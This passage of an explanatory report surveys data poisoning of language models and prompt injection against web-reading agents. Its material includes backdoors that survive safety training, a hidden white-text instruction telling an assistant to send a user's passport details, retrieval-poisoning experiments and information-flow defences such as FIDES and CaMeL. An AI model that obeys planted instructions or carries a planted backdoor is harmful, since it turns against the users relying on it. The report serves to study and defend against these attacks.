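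In each of these cases, the damage still approaches zero as the share of altered data does. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer keeps adding clean data, the model's ordinary writing recovers but the backdoor stays. Even when 0.1% of the data is altered, there may be little to notice. Hu's 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

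### Are larger models safer or more exposed?

A larger training dataset makes an attack harder if the attacker must plant a fixed share of the data, but easier if a fixed number of documents is enough, because a developer who collects more of the web takes in more pages that strangers can write on. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needs 0.1% of them has to plant 10 billion, or about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An attacker who needs only 250 documents of that length has to plant 0.0000042% of the tokens.

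For gibberish backdoors, the evidence favors the second answer up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens would use 38 times as much data, a step nearly as large as the whole range the team covered, from 6 billion to 260 billion. Commercial developers may also use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The team tested 40, but only in its two smaller model sizes.

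Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also more exposed because the same amount of poison affects them more. They trained models of three sizes on the same poisoned data, and the backdoor's success rose with each increase in size. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, though, so their expectation that the trend continues in much bigger models is an extrapolation.

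It is also unclear how much of a backdoor's effect commercial post-training would remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining, using a large amount of poisoned data. Many developers now also train on a smaller, higher-quality set of documents between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive that step.

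## What happens when an AI system acts on a page it cannot trust?

An assistant that searches the web reads new pages while it answers, so an attacker can mislead it without touching its training data. A false statement on a page can change its answer, and a planted instruction can lead it to send email or spend money if it has those abilities. In tests from 2026, leading models often recommended invented products but seldom followed planted instructions. Rules that stop an assistant from acting on untrusted data blocked every attack in several published tests, but assistants completed fewer tasks under those rules.

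### One stream of text

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to compare three hotels in Lisbon and book the best one. The assistant's software handles the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the text of the hotels' pages. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software stores these as separate messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "tool", but joins them into a single string whenever it calls the model.

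An ordinary database program can keep a customer's text in a separate field that the computer never runs as a command. A language model has no such field, and only its training inclines it to treat a hotel's page differently from Maria's request. Schneier and Raghavan write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that no mechanism exists to mark a token's privileges.

In a prompt injection attack, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in 2022, attackers can imitate the markers that developers put around a page. Software can remove the imitations, but it can't remove every sentence that reads like a request, because honest pages contain requests too. For example, a hotel's page may ask guests to phone the front desk if they will arrive after midnight.

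### A false fact and a hidden instruction

Suppose the worst of the three hotels adds to its page a false claim that it won a national award for cleanliness, and the assistant ranks it first. The assistant has done what Maria asked, but it relied on a false claim, so it gives her the wrong answer.

Now suppose the page is accurate but also contains a hidden instruction, written in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to send the user's passport details to a stranger. The false fact changed only the assistant's answer, but this instruction can change what the assistant does. If the assistant obeys, Maria may still get a good comparison, and she may not notice that anything else happened.

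A false fact can also lead to a bad action. Maria asked the assistant to book the best hotel, and it will now pay for the wrong one. But the false fact can influence only a choice that Maria had already asked the assistant to make. With a hidden instruction, the hotel's owner can try to make the assistant do anything its tools allow.

A digital signature would stop neither attack, because the hotel's owner can sign his own page. If the attacker is a guest who wrote a review, the website may sign the review along with the rest of the page. The signature might help Maria prove later what the hotel had claimed, but it can't help her assistant decide whether to believe the hotel.

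### Planting facts for a model to find

Researchers call the first kind of attack retrieval poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for it to succeed. The search software has to select the attacker's text for the question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. They met the second condition by having GPT-4 write a short passage supporting a false answer, and the first by putting the question in front of that passage, since the software selects text that resembles the question.

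The researchers added five such texts for each question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the false answer to 97 of 100 questions. This was close to the best case for an attacker, because 96% of the five texts the system retrieved per question were planted. When they left out the copied question, planted texts made up 48% of what the system retrieved, and the attack's success rate fell to 69%.

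On the open web, an attacker doesn't know what people will ask. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that research agents, which run many searches and then write a report, reword the user's question, so they may never find the one new page an attacker publishes. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, got around this by targeting pages that agents already retrieve often. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents and noted which Reddit threads and other pages open to public contributions came up repeatedly. Their software then added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the search engine's excerpt from one such page, without changing the live page.

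The three agents received the altered excerpt in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. One of the agents, Co-STORM, mentioned it in 30.7% of all its reports. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and the team chose topics on which people often ask strangers for advice. The team didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. Commercial agents probably differ in their exposure, since pages open to public contributions supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent.

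Newer models can also be misled by false facts. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a private search environment from 72,039 real web pages and added 770 pages that promoted invented brands but contained no instructions to the agent. Ten models each answered 120 shopping questions and could search and open pages for up to ten rounds.

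The false claims took three forms, with the same number of planted pages for each. Some pages, such as forum posts, just made the claim. Others put it in a buying guide or review, and the most elaborate ones supported it with made-up ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often four of the models recommended an invented brand, as a percentage of the runs in which they saw one on a planted page. The last column is for agents whose developer instructions warned them about manipulated pages.

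| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Made-up evidence | Made-up evidence, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7 | 59.3 | 69.4 | 60.3 |

The team counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering", so the rates are somewhat higher than if it had counted only answers that put the brand first. The percentages are consistent with only about 60 runs each, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Using an invented brand also makes the attack easier, because no honest page contradicts the claims about it.

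With the warning, agents looked up and read independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs, up from about 2%. The warning also increased their token use by an average of 24.5%. Warned agents checked equally often whichever kind of page they saw, but they still recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs with bare claims and 38.6% of runs with made-up evidence. Several pages that agree are good evidence only if different people wrote them, and an agent usually can't tell whether they did.

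### How often do hidden instructions work?

Developers have made more progress against hidden instructions. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it. The test, from the security firm Gray Swan, measured how often an attacker succeeded on the first attempt and within 15 attempts.

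| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not quoted | 43.9% |

If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%

The measured rate was 20.0%, so the attempts weren't independent. Some situations are probably much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts in a difficult one add little. An attacker on the web can also reach many assistants with one page. If 100,000 assistants read a page whose hidden instruction works 0.2% of the time, about 200 of them will follow it.

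Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without Anthropic's extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

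In Gray Swan's test, single attempts to attack Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. When the model ran as a browser agent, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The browser agent's low rate was due more to Anthropic's safeguards than to the model itself. According to the same article, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Developers' own published figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking them.

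The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). Attackers may also think of scenarios unlike those tested.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

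Instead of training a model to recognize hidden instructions, a developer can treat them as an integrity problem. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that labels all data by source and tracks the labels as the data moves. This method is called information-flow control. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted:

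T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Maria's request is trusted and a hotel's page is untrusted, so once the model has read both, whatever it writes is untrusted. A separate program, which hidden text can't manipulate, checks every action before the agent takes it. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the label is T.

This is Biba's low-water mark applied to a conversation, and it has the same drawback. As soon as the assistant reads a hotel's page, it can no longer book a room. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that decides what to do next. For Maria's request, it could work like this:

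1. The planner reads Maria's request and asks for the three hotels' pages.
2. FIDES stores the pages in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted.
3. The planner has a second model, which has no tools, read the pages and answer "A", "B" or "C".
4. The planner reads that one letter and books the hotel.

The second model may come across the hidden instruction, but it has no way to send Maria's passport details to anyone. A choice between three letters also carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, which is too little to pass an instruction on to the planner. The letter is still untrusted, strictly speaking, so the developer has to decide that such a short answer may influence a booking. (The researchers left these restricted answers out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.)

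Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted text, and ordinary software runs the program. A second model extracts facts from pages, and the software tags each fact with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each action, the software checks the tags against a policy. The tags matter because an attacker may change the data in a plan without changing its steps, for example by supplying a different account number for a payment that Maria did request.

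### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with hidden instructions in some of the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no protection, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none against FIDES with its checks on.

Two choices made that zero easier to reach. The researchers labeled a type of data untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. They also didn't count attacks that changed some text but not the agent's actions. That was reasonable for a test of actions, but it leaves out cases like the hotel's false award.

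The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On a simple average, the unprotected agent completes 84.3% of tasks, the basic agent with checks completes 41.9%, and FIDES with the same checks completes 50.0%. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks compares FIDES with the basic agent under the same checks. FIDES completes about 34 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. Some of these losses are intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks should prevent. Others came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and using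 a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

Much of the protection may come from keeping the planner away from untrusted text, even without label checks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on the 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and CaMeL resisted all of them even with its policies off. The system in *SPA* (2026) also plans before reading untrusted data, and only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded with its label checks off. Turning the checks on stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because many tasks require using untrusted data in a later action. For example, an agent might need to call a hotel using the phone number on the hotel's page.

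*APPA* (2026) left out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its standard attacks without any added defense. On AgentThreatBench, agents without a defense completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, and 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With APPA, which helps an agent find another way to finish a task when a rule blocks a step, agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, and none of 720 attacks succeeded. This is a better balance between security and task completion than the other two systems achieved, although the tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

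Finer labels could reduce the problem, but they are hard to track through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model's input may mix several sources in one stream, and developers have to decide which parts to label separately. If a model reads ten pages and writes one paragraph, it is safest to assume that all ten pages influenced every sentence. Dividing the work among more agents limits how far the labels spread, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

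None of this helps Maria find out which hotel is clean. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious document can still make the second model produce a wrong summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could require the content of an action to be trusted, as well as the decision to take it. Under that policy, nothing on a hotel's page could influence the booking, even though Maria wanted the assistant to read those pages.

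### Is every such system open to attack?

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) claimed that any AI that may encounter untrusted training data or input is vulnerable to prompt injection, and that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." By July 2026 he was a little more optimistic, writing that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he cited to support the impossibility claim was about users who trick a model directly and proved nothing about hidden instructions. The reader agreed that present models may always confuse the two kinds of text but thought a different design might not.

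The developers mostly don't dispute the claim. Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers therefore combine several imperfect defenses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's defenses as stricter developer instructions, a technique for setting untrusted text apart, software that detects attacks, and FIDES.

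Schneier's claim is well supported for models, since every model in Gray Swan's published results was fooled at least occasionally. It is weaker for whole systems, because FIDES can stop an attack by blocking the action even when a hidden instruction has fooled the model. How much that protects a user depends on whether the developer labeled the data correctly and wrote the right policy, and on how many blocked tasks the user will tolerate.

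His mention of training data points to a more serious gap. Costa and colleagues assumed that the model was trustworthy, but in experiments by Hu and colleagues, a file path in a user's own request could make a poisoned agent run an attacker's command. In that case, the planner would produce the harmful command from a conversation that contained only trusted text, and a label-based check would presumably allow it.

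## Has web content been altered to mislead AI systems outside the laboratory?

People have put false claims on the live web and got commercial AI systems to repeat them, sometimes within a day. Where the route is clear, the system found the claim through a web search while answering. There appears to be no public report of a confirmed backdoor planted in a commercial model through web data, but such a backdoor would be hard to notice.

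In most of these cases, the publishers wrote false text on their own sites or accounts rather than tampering with someone else's page, so their pages would pass any check for unauthorized changes.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 web domains that copy and translate articles from pro-Kremlin sources. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

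NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based "news" network was writing for chatbots rather than human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread. In its audits, NewsGuard usually words a claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it.

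The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as false in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's own articles, according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

NewsGuard also claimed that chatbots' outputs now incorporate all 3.6 million articles, but a test of 15 claims can't show that. Its evidence that the network is targeting AI is indirect. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there that pushing Russian narratives can "change worldwide AI". This is good evidence of what Dougan wanted, but he may not have been speaking for Pravda.

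### A much lower count

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

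The links depended heavily on the question. The team asked each question 32 times in all, which gives these rates:

| Questions | Answers | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| 5 on obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| 3 on well-known claims that the press had debunked | 96 | 0 |

The question "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" never produced a Pravda link, for example, but questions about more obscure subjects could, such as 13 alleged Pentagon laboratories in Armenia or the alleged killing of NATO generals in Sumy. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", a term from research on search engines for subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If a chatbot searches for a story that only Pravda has published, it finds Pravda. They concluded that the network was probably not "grooming" the models,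 that is, publishing false claims so that developers would train on them or chatbots would retrieve them. They argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

The voids can be harmful even if that argument about the network's intentions is right. A publisher that puts out 3.6 million articles will fill many gaps without looking for them, and a person who asks about Armenian laboratories gets the same answer whether or not the network meant to fill that one.

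### What the prompts do to the result

NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did. The later study used the question "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no" and to list its sources. A chatbot has to contradict the user to answer the first question correctly, but can answer "no" to the second.

Both results could be right. If NewsGuard's neutral wordings made up a third of its test and produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two wordings would need to average about 48% to reach 33.5% overall:

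(5 + 48 + 48) / 3 ≈ 33.7

NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check its results. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize its report for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The breakdown in The Decoder seems to separate the two, at least in the headline figure.

Besides using different prompts, the later study covered four chatbots instead of ten, and it ran after newspapers had been writing about NewsGuard's audit for six weeks. Articles that debunked the Truth Social story may have filled that particular void. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet Pravda's claims, because both teams based their prompts on claims the network was known to spread, and few people ask about those.

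### Training or retrieval?

Meduza (2025) reported that Pravda's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard's own summary refers to "retrieved data", which reaches a chatbot's answers by a different route. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence of retrieval, since the chatbot's software has to find a page before it can cite it. The model may also have seen the same claim in training.

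Answers without links are harder to trace. In the Manchester and Bern study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its 104 answers, but it never linked to Pravda. It could have learned those claims in training, found them on a page it didn't cite, or guessed. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, and their results don't show which explanation is right. Asking the same model the same questions with web search turned off would have helped.

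Pravda content could also plausibly enter training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and developers widely train models on Wikipedia. But a citation in an article doesn't show that a model learned anything from it.

### Later audits

In August 2025 the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's regular audit repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to search the web in real time. The chatbots answered only 69% of the questions in 2024, so the error rate among their answers rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, rather than nearly doubling. The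 audits covered false claims from many sources, so the increase can't be attributed to Pravda.

The most recent test is more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. According to another printing of the story, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A company's chatbot and its search summaries can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist the same false claim.

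Chatbots still repeat false claims from the web in some cases. In another audit from 2026, NewsGuard asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Microsoft's Copilot answered with a false figure from AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that French officials had identified as a network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Copilot cited the site's article, which dated from December 2025, so it had retrieved the figure from the web rather than learned it in training.

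### Poisoning as a protest

Some people publish false text to make AI systems fail. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on a growing movement that hopes to feed future models so much misleading material that people stop finding the models useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes one such community on Reddit, which began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. The article calls it r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai.

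Its best-known success was a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. One post said that Vice President JD Vance, who had just died at 205, had infected Trump with a bite meant to make him immortal. For a time, people who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary saying that he "died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". The summary has apparently since been corrected.

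AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story, which suggests training. Retrieval is much more likely, because the claim was new and the summary changed back with no sign that DuckDuckGo had waited for a new model. The article doesn't show which page the summary drew on or how long it stayed up, and it seems to be the only detailed account, so this case is less certain than the planted-claim tests below.

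The protesters want to damage training, but a summary that was temporarily wrong is little evidence that they can. Their jokes about Trump would also face more competition than jokes about an obscure subject, because the web has a far larger number of accurate pages about him.

Reddit has taken no action against the community because it considers the posts obvious satire, and a person reading about a 205-year-old vice president will probably agree. But the summary left out everything that made the post a joke. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that the protesters do much the same thing as companies that write web pages to get their brands into AI answers, and that whether people call it poisoning depends on their perspective.

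### Nightshade and the artists' case

Artists object that developers of image generators collected their pictures from the web without permission or payment, and that the resulting models can imitate a living artist's style. Website owners can ask crawler operators to stay away, but the operators are free to ignore the request.

Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade for these artists, describing it in a 2023 paper and releasing it in January 2024. It changes a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong thing. For a picture *x* of a dog, the software starts from a picture *y* of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a small change *δ* that solves

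minimize distance(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*y*)), with *δ* too small for people to see

Here *F* is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption reads "dog", but *F* turns it into numbers close to those for a picture of a cat. If a model trains on enough of these pictures, it starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

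In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy". So few pictures are enough because any one subject makes up only a small part of a training set, however large the set is. However, the researchers trained their own copies of the models, and in most tests they further trained a finished model on a fairly small number of new pictures. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that Nightshade has made a commercial image generator worse.

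Developers can also counter Nightshade. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could largely remove them. LightShed doesn't entirely defeat Nightshade's purpose, which its makers say is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying for a license becomes the better choice. Running every picture through a detector adds some cost, but probably much less than a license would.

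The main objection is that poison harms people who have not wronged the artists. TechRadar warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage" in the headline of its article. The large company that the artist is angry with can afford a detector, but a student who trains a small model on a public dataset may not have one. People who use the finished model had no say in which pictures it was trained on.

Artists who poison their pictures can fairly reply that a developer who trains only on licensed work won't download a poisoned one. That reply is weaker for false text on a public forum. The people who saw DuckDuckGo's summary hadn't taken anyone's work, and the next false claim might be about a medicine and contain no jokes.

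### How quickly does a planted claim appear?

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He told Scientific American's podcast, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking within 24 hours. He also invented some traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the podcast's host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI summary named them.

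Schneier (2026) discussed the hot-dog test in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the title is wrong about how the test worked. The effect appeared within a day, and developers don't retrain and release their models overnight, so it almost certainly came from web search. The correction also spread quickly. When a reader of the blog asked Grok about the contest, it described the page as deliberately fake.

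Germain chose an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that search data shows little or no interest in it, so no other page competed with his. When Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a page that ranked herself first, the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had by then given his claim more support, even though the BBC article explained that the claim was false.

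A larger test found the same pattern. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published 27 articles on nine public platforms in April 2026 and then questioned ten AI search services for a week. Each article contained "markers", which were distinctive phrases or made-up numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. To make sure that an invented topic was new, they first asked all *N* = 10 services about it and calculated

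PKD = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ

where *S*ᵢ is 1 if service *i* already gave a factual answer and 0 if it didn't. They required a value below 0.05. With ten services the smallest value above zero is 0.1, so in practice no service could know anything about the topic.

The services cited one of the articles in 17.5% of 1,004 answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%. The next table includes only services that cited an article on the topic, starting from the day each first did so.

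| Topic | Services that cited it, of 10 | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The product and the concept were equally new to the web, but a question about what to buy has many other possible answers. The fastest services took about 24 hours to cite an article, and the slowest took more than five days. In a separate test, the services didn't cite a self-hosted WordPress blog within a week, even after 40 posts, so Germain's personal site probably had an advantage over a stranger's.

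The same researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and the firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes. One AI search service cited a post within the hour. This single purchase shows that such promotion is for sale, but not how often it succeeds.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They found or created 56 data voids and published one page for each. Their content appeared in 31% of test conditions across ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited it included a warning. Skeptical questions reduced the success rate only slightly. Like the hot dog experiment, this one assumes that something has already prompted the user to ask about the planted term.

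24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути* reports that after the BBC's test, Google changed its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but that researchers could still repeat the trick after the change.

### False answers without an attacker

A false answer doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead an AI system. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how Google's AI search gave him false information from the fictional website of a real company. The site presented a multinational oil storage business whose phone numbers also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service. Someone evidently wanted to fool people, but nothing shows that they had AI in mind.

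Web content may sometimes mislead AI systems without anyone intending it to. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) reports that Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs when it described a September 2025 Google search update that never happened. The blog posts were apparently AI-generated, and other automated sites had copied the story until it seemed to have several sources. An auditor who saw only Perplexity's answer couldn't tell this from a deliberate campaign.

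### Has anyone planted a backdoor in a commercial model?

None of these cases involves a backdoor or shows that false web text changed a commercial model through training. Both large field tests from 2026 excluded training from their scope.

The lack of reports would be reassuring if someone would probably have noticed a backdoor. Let *π* be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a commercial model contains one, and let *d* be the probability that a real one would by now have been discovered and made public. Given that nobody has reported one, the probability becomes

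*π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*)

With made-up values of *π* = 10% and *d* = 90%, the lack of reports lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. If *d* is only 5%, the probability falls to 9.5%.

The value of *d* is probably small. Only the attacker knows the trigger, and general tests did not expose the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built. Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for suspicious documents. A developer who found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly, and an attacker who intends to use one has a strong reason to keep it secret.

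On the other hand, perhaps few people have tried to plant documents for training. Someone who does has to wait months to learn whether a developer kept the documents and whether post-training removed their effect. Germain, by contrast, had his result the next day, and a company can get its product into AI answers for $14.

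## What do present web standards prove about a page?

The operator of a crawler can usually be sure which domain sent a page and that nobody changed it on the way, but can't prove this to a developer who later trains on the crawler's copy. Some newer standards produce signatures that anyone can check afterward, although few articles seem to have them yet. None of these standards can show that an article is true or that every reader got the same version.

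Suppose Ana Ruiz, a newspaper reporter, writes that a manufacturer has recalled lot 4471 of its amoxicillin, and a photographer takes a picture of the bottles. The newspaper's server passes the article to a content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites on computers close to readers. A crawler downloads the article from there and stores it for AI developers. If someone changes the lot number at any of these points, people who rely on the article may keep taking the recalled pills.

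### HTTPS protects one connection

When the crawler connects over HTTPS, the delivery network's computer sends it a certificate, a file in which an organization called a certificate authority has signed a statement that a public key belongs to the newspaper's domain. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The delivery network's computer then signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, and both sides agree on temporary secret keys that encrypt and authenticate everything else. Someone who runs the Wi-Fi or the cable between them can't change the lot number without the crawler's software detecting it.

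The crawler also has the temporary keys, so its operator could have invented the article, as the recipient could with a message authentication code. A developer who receives the crawl a year later has to trust the operator's account of what the newspaper sent.

The protection also covers only part of the article's route. Backman, Richer and Sporny point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024) that TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, covers a single connection, while a message may cross several. The delivery network decrypts the article when it arrives from the newspaper and encrypts it again for the crawler, and could change the text in between.

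HTTPS also can't reveal that an intruder has changed a page on the newspaper's own server, because the server will send the altered version over a secure connection. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft *Subresource Integrity* (2026) notes that such mechanisms "authenticate only the server, not the content". A stranger who buys the newspaper's domain name after it expires can also get a valid certificate for it.

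### Subresource Integrity fixes the hash of a script

News pages often load scripts from other companies, for example to draw a chart. An intruder who replaces the script on the chart company's server can use it to rewrite the lot number in every reader's browser. Subresource Integrity lets the newspaper prevent this by putting the hash of the expected script in its own page, in an "integrity" attribute next to the script's address. The browser then makes the following check:

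1. It reads the attribute and ignores any hash whose algorithm it doesn't support. Every browser that follows the draft supports SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512.
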